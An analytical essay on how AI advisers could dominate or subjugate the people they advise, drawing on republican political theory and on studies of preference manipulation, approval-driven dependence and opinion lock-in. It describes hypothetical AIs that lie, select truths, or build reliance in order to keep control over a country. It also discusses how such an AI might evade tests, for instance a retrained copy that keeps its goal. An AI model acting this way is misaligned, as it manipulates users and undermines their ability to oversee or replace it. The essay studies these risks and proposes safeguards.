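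A kind adviser would recommend the hard task every day, and she would get the full 1. Her guarantee would still be 0.46, because she couldn't protect herself if the adviser changed. This is why Oberman describes the definition as Pettit's idea of freedom "made quantitative". It gives a number to the position of the slave with the kindly master. But the definition leaves out part of Pettit's theory. Republicans ask what someone can do with impunity, whereas the formula counts the worst message the adviser could send, even if a court would ruin the company for sending it. An investigator could correct for this by excluding messages that the law reliably prevents.

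### Why the sixteenth round matters

An adviser can build reliance without having a hostile goal. In Oberman's model, it may just be rewarded for approval. Each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent. The less helpful answer earns less approval now, but dependent users question the adviser less and rate the same answer more highly, so the adviser earns more approval later.

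Oberman works this out with different numbers. A reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 in the round it is sent and removes only 1% of the user's remaining independence. Reliance doesn't fade, each unit of it adds one unit of approval per round, and the adviser values approval in the next round at 95% of approval now. One such message in the first round therefore lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and adds 0.01, before discounting, in each later round. If the adviser's memory of the user is wiped after fifteen rounds, and her reliance returns to zero, the discounted gains from the fourteen later rounds total about 0.097. That is less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser does best by always being helpful. If the wipe comes after sixteen rounds, the gains total about 0.102, and the adviser does better by building reliance.

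The adviser's reward is the same in fifteen rounds as in sixteen. In a safety test made up of fifteen-round sessions, the adviser would look perfectly helpful. With the same numbers and no memory wipes, its best strategy would be to build reliance for 64 rounds, until its user followed it about 47% of the time.

A check at launch doesn't help either, because nobody relies on the adviser yet. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on reliance would limit how much of her guarantee the user loses, and that wiping the memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes harm that has already happened. Oberman also points out that the people enforcing the cap would be users themselves, like the advised country's members of parliament.

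The model covers only people who either follow the adviser's advice or do what they would have done anyway. It leaves out anyone who uses the advice to form her own plan, so it can't describe the teacher who spent a year thinking over the AI's arguments against self-government. It also leaves out changes in what people want, which Oberman sets aside for future work. A supplement to the paper puts Lukes's third dimension of power in this category. The model can therefore describe a citizen who still wants self-government but has lost the habit of insisting on it, but not one who has stopped wanting it.

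### When the measuring rod moves

Oberman measures a loss by comparing what a person can get now with what she could have got at the start, judging both by the standards she had at the start. The comparison is harder to interpret if her standards have changed.

Suppose a citizen of the advised country would have given self-government a score of 10 and cheap electricity a score of 2 in the first year, but has reversed those scores by the twentieth. The ministries gave her self-government and expensive electricity, while the AI gives her cheap electricity and no self-government. The change is a loss from 10 to 2 by her old scores and a gain from 2 to 10 by her new ones. Both calculations are correct, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the AI has helped or harmed her.

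People answering a yearly satisfaction survey would judge by whatever standards they held that year, so the results could improve steadily while the country lost everything its citizens had once cared about. An AI whose reward depends on the survey can raise its score by running the country better or by changing what people expect, and no one could tell which it had done from the survey alone.

Oberman's guarantee partly avoids the problem. In the model, relying more on the adviser never increases what a person can guarantee herself, whichever fixed set of wants an investigator measures it by, provided the adviser can recommend anything she might have done anyway. An investigator could therefore say, without choosing between the citizen's old and new wants, that she has become less able to protect herself, though how much this matters to her still depends on which wants count.

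Measuring people's preferences can also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form their preferences when asked about them, and that the answer depends on whether they have to choose, rate or name a price. A citizen who has told pollsters every year that she is content may have become more attached to that answer by repeating it.

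### Earlier wants or later ones?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose wants an AI should serve if it can change those wants. Most training methods assume that each person's preferences are fixed, and represent them with a "reward function" that scores what the AI does. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward function change, partly because of the AI.

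In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. An AI that tries to maximize the sum of his scores as he gives them loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third, so it will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he will be pleased with the result.

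Serving only Bob's original wants would protect him here, but it fails in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when he first met the AI, serving his original wants would have meant keeping him one, and pulling him back if he began to doubt.

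Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose wants count, and find a problem with each.

| Whose wants the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Their wants at the end | The AI gains in the same way, and earlier objections count for nothing |
| Their wants at the start | The AI holds people to wants they would have outgrown |
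| The wants they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those wants, and may still push them in a bad direction |
| Their wants at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of those wants unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their wants now, with no thought for later | The AI may offer clickbait, and can't carry out long plans |
| One set of wants that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
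| The wants of every version of the person, none of whom may prefer having no AI | Often the AI can satisfy them all only by doing nothing |

These rules lead to different conclusions about the advised country. If citizens' wants at the end count, the AI served them well. If their wants at the start count, it should have returned control to the 60% who wanted it, even if they would later have had good reasons to regret this. The rule that every version of a citizen must agree would have kept the AI out of land and energy decisions altogether if the AI had to satisfy people who put self-government first.

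Applying the rule about wants people would have developed without the AI again requires Dahl's p₂, which is unknown. Carroll and colleagues define influence in the same way, as the difference between how someone's wants change and how they would have changed if the AI had done nothing, which they admit is hard to determine in practice. They also point out that the mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's scores would also fit a man who dreads therapy until an AI persuades him to try it, and many people would approve of the AI in that case.

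Investigators can report how the result looks by both the old standards and the new ones without deciding whose wants count. To say whether anybody was wronged, they also need an argument about which changes are legitimate.

Later work has mostly refined that argument. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, and that they can't tell which to follow without knowing what caused them. Designers would then treat a citizen who changed her mind after considering more evidence differently from one who had stopped considering it. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. They argue that designers should govern how an AI affects these layers over time, for example by allowing only changes that people endorse on reflection.

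Polls would be more informative if they distinguished between the layers. One man may want the AI to run the grid this year because bills are low, yet still think of himself as a citizen who governs himself. Another may want the same thing but no longer think of himself that way. A poll on how they would vote counts them together, although only the second has changed in the deeper way. Even with better polls, Oberman's model would still lack a way to measure how far an adviser has moved people's wants.

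### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in ordinary use, examining 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude models screened and rated the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read private messages. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the company's staff and models helped to judge its product.

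Researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In those conversations, the AI had usually agreed too readily with something the user already believed. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

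The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found users who had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and users who had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages the AI wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found nobody in this sample whose value judgments the AI had distorted.

That last result is very weak evidence about whether AI changes what people want. Sharma and colleagues could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Like Bachrach and Baratz's search for hidden grievances, this method misses anyone who has stopped caring. The study also covered single conversations, whereas the advised country's opinions changed over twenty years.

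In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that dependence and approval go together, but doesn't prove it, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The share of risky conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

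### Falling diversity without a hidden aim

An AI could narrow the range of opinions in a population even if it had no desires. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how. A woman tells a chatbot her opinion, and its makers train the next version on what users like her have said. The new version repeats the opinion to her, and she becomes more confident because she takes it as independent confirmation. She then tells the chatbot so, and its makers train it on what she says again.

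In their mathematical model, people and one AI try to estimate some unknown quantity. The group settles on a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each person's opinion, and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives the AI's. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the right answer. In a simulation with 100 artificial people, each played by a small language model, opinions on all four topics ended up near one extreme. Real people may be harder to move, since they also talk to one another and sometimes check the facts.

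Qiu and colleagues then studied 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the feedback loop is real, variety should start to fall faster when a new version replaces an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three version changes in the data. The overall trends were less clear, because variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested less variety after a new version, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

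Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why variety fell. Messages to a chatbot are an imperfect guide to what people think. Someone may stop asking about religion because a new version is better at spreadsheets and they now use it for those instead. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, which could tell these explanations apart.

A feedback loop like the one in the study could have reduced the advised country's support for taking back control from 60% to 2%, even if the AI's hidden goal had no effect. Investigators could check this by running a copy of the AI that learns from users in the same way but has no goal about land or energy. If the copy gives the same one-sided account of the ministries, the goal probably didn't produce the slant.

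### Tests that could clear the AI

Investigators in the country the AI advises would have to decide in advance which results would count in the AI's favour. For example, they could agree that a difference of less than five percentage points in support for the AI's control is too small to matter, and survey enough people to detect any larger difference.

They could start by withdrawing the AI's advice in stages. They would divide the country into forty districts, and each year for four years, ten randomly chosen districts would switch to a neutral adviser for questions about land and energy. A drought or a scandal would affect both the districts that had switched and those still waiting, so it couldn't explain a gap between them. They could compare the first ten districts with the last ten for three years. A gap that stayed below five points throughout would clear the AI.

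Three years may be too short for the AI's influence to fade. Teng and colleagues found that a single conversation could still affect people's judgments two weeks later, and nobody knows how long the effect of twenty years with the AI would last. Oberman's d gives a rough estimate of how fast reliance fades. At 5% a round, reliance would halve in about fourteen rounds, but changed wants may not fade at all. Investigators should also check that people in the switched districts have started to hear about the ministries' successes, because steady support is weak evidence if they still get their opinions from cousins who use the AI.

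Investigators could apply Williams's test by telling a random half of a large sample that the AI aims to keep control, and showing them the evidence. Steady support after this disclosure would not be enough to clear the AI, because people may know that an adviser is biased and not know how to correct for it. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence, and persuasion by AI persisted after disclosure. So investigators should also give this half the facts the AI left out, and several months to discuss them. The AI passes if support in the two halves still differs by less than five points.

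If support falls, people may only be angry that the AI hid something. Investigators can ask them whether they would accept a different AI, one with no wish to keep control. Someone who says yes has lost trust in this AI but still prefers AI government, and the old advice may or may not be the reason for that preference. Someone who now wants the ministries back has also changed her mind about AI government.

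Another test assigns volunteers by lot to one of two advisers, both of which must say only true things. One adviser tries to keep the AI in charge, and the other tries to bring back the ministries. If both groups end up with the same opinions, selective truth probably can't do what the critics say it did. But the groups may well differ. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment with 336 people on American defence spending, in which chatbots gave the same accurate facts but framed them in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. One conversation shifted people's attitudes. People whose values clashed with the chatbot's may have moved the other way. Opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, so investigators would need to track how each person's opinions change.

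Citizens who settled their opinions years ago may also resist both advisers, even if the AI formed those opinions. A better test would include teenagers, and a subject on which the country has no view yet, such as fishing rights. Investigators could clear the AI only if neither adviser can change these people's opinions either. If the advisers do change them, that shows selective advice can shape opinions, but investigators would still need the logs to find out whether the AI's advice was slanted enough to have formed the opinions of the settled citizens.

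Finally, investigators could check whether the AI was trained to maximise any reward that grew when users came back more often, rated it more highly or voted to keep it. By Oberman's reasoning, approval alone gives an AI reason to make people depend on it if the relationship lasts. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding an AI for ratings people give afterwards can teach it to flatter them or hide information.

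An AI with a harmless written objective could still be misaligned, so investigators would also have to examine what it does. They could take thousands of old questions from the logs and put them to the AI and to a copy retrained to have no preference about who governs. The AI passes if both choose the same facts about the ministries, in the same order and at the same length, and if its logged answers to citizens match. Investigators would need another way to confirm that the retraining had worked, because a copy that kept the goal would give the same slanted answers, and they would clear the AI by mistake.

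An AI could fail this inspection and still pass the experiments if it tried to shape what people wanted but made no measurable difference, perhaps because the electricity was cheap and the rivers were clean. The reverse could happen if an AI with no aim of its own changed everybody's mind by accident.

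## What each theory says about the same seven cases

An AI that changed everybody's mind by accident would dominate people according to some theories but not others. Applying every theory to the same cases makes these disagreements easier to see.

Suppose five countries each have an AI adviser that nearly everyone consults. None of the AIs holds office yet, but in each country 98% of citizens are about to vote to put theirs in charge of land and energy. No court, regulator or rival adviser can stop or punish any of the AIs for what it says.

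- The lying AI invents blackouts and blames them on the old ministries.
- The selective AI says only true things, but chooses them so that people will want it in charge.
- The approval-trained AI learned to sound reassuring because users rated reassuring answers highly. This made people lose interest in governing themselves, but neither the AI nor its makers know that.
- The benevolent AI steered people towards the consensus, and its policies would serve them well.
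- The restrained AI knows how to shape what people want but has always given balanced advice, so its users made up their own minds.

The other two cases involve only humans in an ordinary democracy. The first is compulsory schooling, with a published curriculum and inspectors. The second is a movement that persuades masters to stop beating their apprentices, without any change in the law.

Lukes asks whether people would choose differently if they were free of the power in question. Pettit asks whether an agent can interfere with their choices unchecked. In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett departs from the main republican account and asks whether known and enforced rules constrain the power. Williams asks whether people would keep their view once they understood how they came to hold it, and Forst asks whether they can demand a justification and get one. In the table, "yes" means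 that the power fails the test, and "unless" introduces the fact that would reverse the verdict.

| Case | Lukes | Pettit | Lovett | Williams and Forst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying AI | Yes, unless people who knew the truth would choose the same | Yes, unless somebody could catch and punish the lies | Yes, unless somebody enforces known rules about its advice | Yes, unless people have other good reasons and would keep their view |
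| Selective AI | Open until somebody learns what people would choose with all the facts | Yes, unless misleading people would cost it something | Yes, unless somebody enforces known rules about how it selects | Williams: open until people learn how it chose. Forst: yes, unless it reveals its aim and people can question it |
| Approval-trained AI | Open until somebody learns what people would have chosen, and whether its makers could have known | No, unless the AI or its makers learn that it moves votes | Probably yes, unless people could easily do without it | Williams: yes, unless people would keep their view. Forst: no, unless somebody knowingly relied on the effect |
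| Benevolent AI | No, unless people free of its influence would rather govern themselves | Yes, unless something could stop it from turning on them | Yes, unless somebody enforces known rules about its advice | Williams: no, unless people would drop their view on learning its cause. Forst: yes, unless people can make it justify itself |
| Restrained AI | No, unless it has begun to use its ability | Yes, unless using the ability would cost it something | Yes, unless somebody enforces known rules about its advice | No, unless its power already explains why people accept it |
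| Compulsory schooling | No, unless the lessons serve somebody else at the pupils' expense | To some degree, unless every use of the power had to serve the pupils | No, unless teachers can ignore the rules | No, unless former pupils would reject the lessons on learning why they got them |
| Reform movement | No, unless it misled people against their own interests | No, unless it could mislead or punish people with impunity | No, unless people would pay dearly for ignoring it | No, unless people agreed because of its power over them |

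### Verdicts open to dispute

The theories disagree most about the approval-trained AI. For Pettit, it doesn't dominate, because nobody knows about its effect. Lovett's test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, depends partly on how hard it is to leave. An employer doesn't dominate someone who can easily find an equally good job, because that person depends too little on the present one. The same would apply to someone who could easily find another adviser. The encyclopedia also describes Christopher Lebron's view that bosses come to dominate by accepting and promoting myths that justify their position. For Lebron, sincerely believing the myth is no defence. Lukes would treat the AI's makers like his drug company, which exercises power over customers if its managers could have checked the medicine. He seems right, since a company that could have found the effect with one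 survey shouldn't benefit from never having run it.

The restrained AI has done nothing, yet the republicans condemn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical in which Columbus sailed around the edges of the Americas without landing and never used his power to destroy the societies there. It would be strange to call this a history of European domination. Pettit would answer that the AI's power over its users is a reason for concern in itself, however unlikely the AI is to use it. If its makers would need a year of extra training to teach it to shape wants, its users would face possible rather than actual domination.

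Ian Shapiro recognizes an intermediate case, in which people are vulnerable to domination but nobody dominates them. He thinks this too is an injustice. This case seems to best describe the restrained AI's users, who can fairly complain that nothing protects them but not that the AI has done anything to them.

As for the benevolent AI, Luck points out that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a republic. Luck takes this to suggest that Pettit may be less hostile to powerful machines than Sparrow is, though he grants that the remark may be rhetorical. The case also depends on what "serving people well" means. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, argue that an AI assists people only if it helps them pursue their own plans. Suppose a woman wanted to sit on her town council, and the benevolent AI talked her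 into wanting a garden instead because gardens are easier to provide. It hasn't assisted her in this sense, however much she enjoys the garden.

Schooling is a hard case for republicans because children can't control the adults who have power over them. In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, Gheaus (2020) asks whether the adults' power has to serve the child's interests, including the interest in becoming able to decide for themselves. She concludes that two other tests, popular control and known procedures, aren't suitable for children. By her test, parents have more power than they need, partly because they can keep other adults away from the child. Gheaus proposes universal day care and a public system of godparents, so that several people share the power. By the same reasoning, compulsory schooling might reduce domination overall, though it couldn't remove it.

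Dumitru (2018), in *Freedom as non-domination, education and the common avowable interests of pupils*, proposes reforms that would make Romanian schools track the interests children share and are ready to avow. Tracking these interests is a sensible aim for a school but a weak test of one, because lessons help form the interests that pupils avow. Civics lessons may also fail Williams's stricter principle, because the state forces children to attend them.

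The reform movement seems innocent by every test, but Lukes's original definition makes this less clear because it depends on harm to interests, and the masters lose an easy way to frighten apprentices into working harder. To clear the movement, an analyst has to say that the masters have no real interest in cruelty, or that something outweighs that interest. Most people would agree, but they would be making a moral judgement, not predicting what masters would choose.

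Pettit clears the reformers but would say the masters still dominate the apprentices. A master who has given up beating because he now thinks it wrong could change his mind again, and no law would stop him. Melvin Rogers, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, thinks legal reform isn't enough either. Drawing on nineteenth-century black American writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart, he argues that American slavery rested on a belief that black people were worth less, so ending racial domination also required white Americans to change what they valued. If he is right, ending domination sometimes requires people to reshape what others want, so a test that condemned all such reshaping would be a bad one.

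### The trade-off between capacity and interests

An investigator can apply Pettit's test without knowing what anybody really wants. People who disagree about the value of self-government could still agree on whether the AI is able to mislead voters without being punished. Lukes and Haglund quote Colin Hay, who hoped for this kind of analysis, one that critics could share even if they would never agree on whether the powerful were acting legitimately.

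But this test gives the same verdict on the lying, benevolent and restrained AIs, and it clears the approval-trained AI. A government that relied on this test alone would worry about the restrained AI, which has done nothing, and ignore the approval-trained AI, which may have changed the minds of a whole country.

Lukes's test distinguishes the lying AI from the benevolent one, but only if somebody knows what people would choose without the AI. Nobody may ever know that for the selective and approval-trained AIs. While the question is open, the makers can keep asking for another study before anyone restrains their product.

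Governments could use the two tests for different decisions. Pettit argues that a complaint about domination need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, because people can address it to a state that can put things right. A government could therefore require outside checks on every adviser with a large audience, much as it inspects every restaurant kitchen, without implying that any of them had harmed anyone. These checks would be justified even if no evidence of harm ever emerged. To blame a company or make it pay compensation, a court would need evidence that its AI had harmed people, so it would again have to ask what they would otherwise have wanted.

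### Adding reversibility, exit and opposition

Another way to narrow the capacity test is to ask how firmly the power holds people. Pettit reports that Kolodny thinks an inequality of power is less objectionable when it is brief, applies in few settings or is easy to escape. A combined test might condemn an unchecked adviser only if people would also struggle to reverse its effects, leave it or hear the case against it. This would clear the restrained AI in a country with plenty of rival advisers. It shouldn't clear the lying AI there, because people who believe a lie don't know they have a reason to leave.

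One objection is that whoever shapes what people want can manage these conditions too. For example, a country may have the legal right to take back its power stations but nobody left who can run them. An AI could cause this just by truthfully telling school leavers that engineering pays badly. Having human crews run the grid for one month every few years would reveal the problem, because this tests what people can do, whatever they want.

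Exit has a different weakness. A woman can stop consulting the AI, but she can't escape the policies that her neighbours vote for on its advice. It would also be hard for everyone to leave together. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer, argued that a despot's power depends on his subjects' obedience, so they could bring him down by refusing to obey. Pettit calls this a fallacy, because they would need a plan that each of them could expect the others to follow. Unlike a right to close one's own account, the vote in the advised country provides such a plan.

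An AI might even welcome a few opponents, since they make a vote look fair. It could quote the most eccentric of them whenever somebody asked for the other side. Pettit, in a passage Sparrow quotes, says that people must be able to challenge every idea behind a state's actions "from every corner of the society". Investigators could look at what the opponents have changed instead of counting them. If they have never made the AI drop a plan it cared about, their presence is weak evidence of a real check, though an AI that knew about this measure might give way on small things.

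So the objection is strongest against safeguards that work only if people want to use them. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect people who have never heard of them. A rule that assigned each district a different adviser by lot every five years would protect contented citizens as well as suspicious ones. Parliament could still repeal the rule on the AI's advice, so a country would do best to adopt it before relying on the AI and to make it hard to repeal.

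Simpson would ask who protects people from the body that enforces the rule, since anyone strong enough to check a government is strong enough to dominate a citizen. Pettit replies by distinguishing agents that make their own plans from teams that only carry out ready-made ones. Drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but these rules give them no plan for attacking cyclists. An oversight board could likewise be limited to a short list of powers, such as publishing an AI's logs and moving a district to another adviser, with no power to advise anyone itself. This would make the board safer for citizens but weaker against the AI, which can make new plans to get around everything on the list.

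### Governing how wants form

Kanwal and Tran would object that these tests start from the wrong question. Parents, schools and newspapers all shape people's preferences, and software already does so on a large scale. In one experiment they cite, Facebook shifted the emotions that 689,003 users expressed by changing what they saw. An adviser that millions of people consult can't avoid changing their preferences. Kanwal and Tran therefore ask how to govern this influence, and propose that an AI should pursue people's well-being within five limits.

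The advised country's AI could easily satisfy two of the limits. Under one, the AI must not cause too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as passing wants and lasting values. A man who no longer cares about self-government has less inner conflict than one who still misses it. Under the other, people must endorse what happened to them according to the preferences they hold at the end, when 98% of them are content. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a longer period, but the country's young citizens have been content all their lives.

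Another limit restricts how far the AI moves people's preferences from where they would otherwise have been. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] with the AI, E[θₜ] in the baseline),

where θₜ stands for a person's preferences, E for their expected value and d for a measure of distance. The gap at any one time, and the sum of the gaps over the years, must both stay below a ceiling. If support for the AI's control stands in for preferences, the gap in the advised country's twentieth year is the same as Dahl's M, so it could be 58 points or zero. This limit therefore needs the same counterfactual as Lukes's test. Somebody also has to choose the baseline, and for education Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor.

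The remaining two limits help more. When an AI is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open. It also must not make people more mistaken, on average, about facts that affect their preferences. To check this second limit, auditors could compare what the selective AI's users believe about the old ministries with the ministries' records, and test whether the AI's answers make the errors worse. They wouldn't need to know what anyone would have wanted without the AI. The limit on error could therefore rule out the selective AI, a case Lukes's test doesn't settle, and allow the restrained AI, which fails Pettit's test. It wouldn't rule out an AI that gradually reduced people's interest in politics without giving them false beliefs.

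The reform movement shows why Kanwal and Tran can't avoid moral judgements. If it cut support for beating apprentices from 70% to 5%, it moved people's preferences further than the advised country's AI did. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences involve harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence. But somebody then has to decide which preferences are harmful, and an AI with that authority might classify distrust of AI as harmful.

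Defenders of the AI can add that a consensus may simply be right. Hardly anyone today argues for slavery, and that doesn't make the agreement suspicious. A test that required active opposition would require a country to have some defenders of slavery. It should be enough that someone could dissent and be heard. Citizens of the advised country may be right that the AI runs the power stations better than the ministries did, and learning this from the AI doesn't make it false. But even if they are right, they could still be unable to take the stations back if the AI later ran them badly.

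### What "subjugation" adds

Pettit's 1997 definition, which Sparrow quotes, sets the same conditions for anyone who "dominates or subjugates another". A year earlier, as Gheaus notes, Pettit wrote that parents have "subjugating power" over their children in a society without safeguards. If the two words mean the same thing, the restrained AI subjugates its users, which hardly anyone would say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, theorists have done little to explain how domination relates to subjugation or oppression.

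The political theorist Iris Marion Young is an exception in the case of oppression. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) explains, she thought justice concerned more than who gets what, and also required institutions that let people develop their abilities and make decisions together. Young's *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014) treats domination and oppression as two constraints that prevent this. People are dominated when others can decide the conditions of their actions and they have no such say in return. Oppression makes it harder for people to develop and use their abilities, or to express what they need, think and feel. Young lists five forms: exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence.

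Young uses "oppression" the way the social movements of the 1960s and 1970s did. The word once meant mainly tyranny, but they also applied it to the effects of ordinary habits and rules that nobody questions. Oppression in this sense can exist without a tyrant or a group of oppressors, though she thinks it always benefits some group other than the oppressed one.

The restrained AI dominates its users on Pettit's view but doesn't oppress them. The approval-trained AI may oppress its users without dominating them. If they can no longer explain why anyone would want to govern themselves, they have lost an ability, although nobody meant to take it from them. Young might hesitate to call this oppression, because she holds that oppression happens to social groups, which exist only in relation to other groups. A whole nation is not obviously such a group, though it might become one if relying on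 the AI gave its people a way of life that set them apart from people elsewhere.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's introduction describes one sort of unconstrained power as "preventing the subjugated from seeing themselves or the world on their own terms". This suggests a meaning for "subjugated" that combines Young's two ideas. People are subjugated when another agent has unchecked power over them and has used it to weaken their ability to recognise that power or object to it. The lying AI subjugates its users in this sense. The restrained AI does not, and neither does a school whose pupils leave better able to argue with it.

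This makes subjugation harder to prove than domination. An accuser has to show that the AI's power is unchecked and that people would have been better able to object without its influence. The accuser should also explain how the AI weakened their ability to object. London and Heidari complain that writers on AI ethics often group very different wrongs under fairness and bias. Their own model separates deception, coercion, exploitation, domination and unjustified paternalism. The lying AI deceives people, while the benevolent AI's fault, if it has one, may be paternalism. Fact-checkers could expose the lies but might find nothing to correct in what the benevolent AI said.
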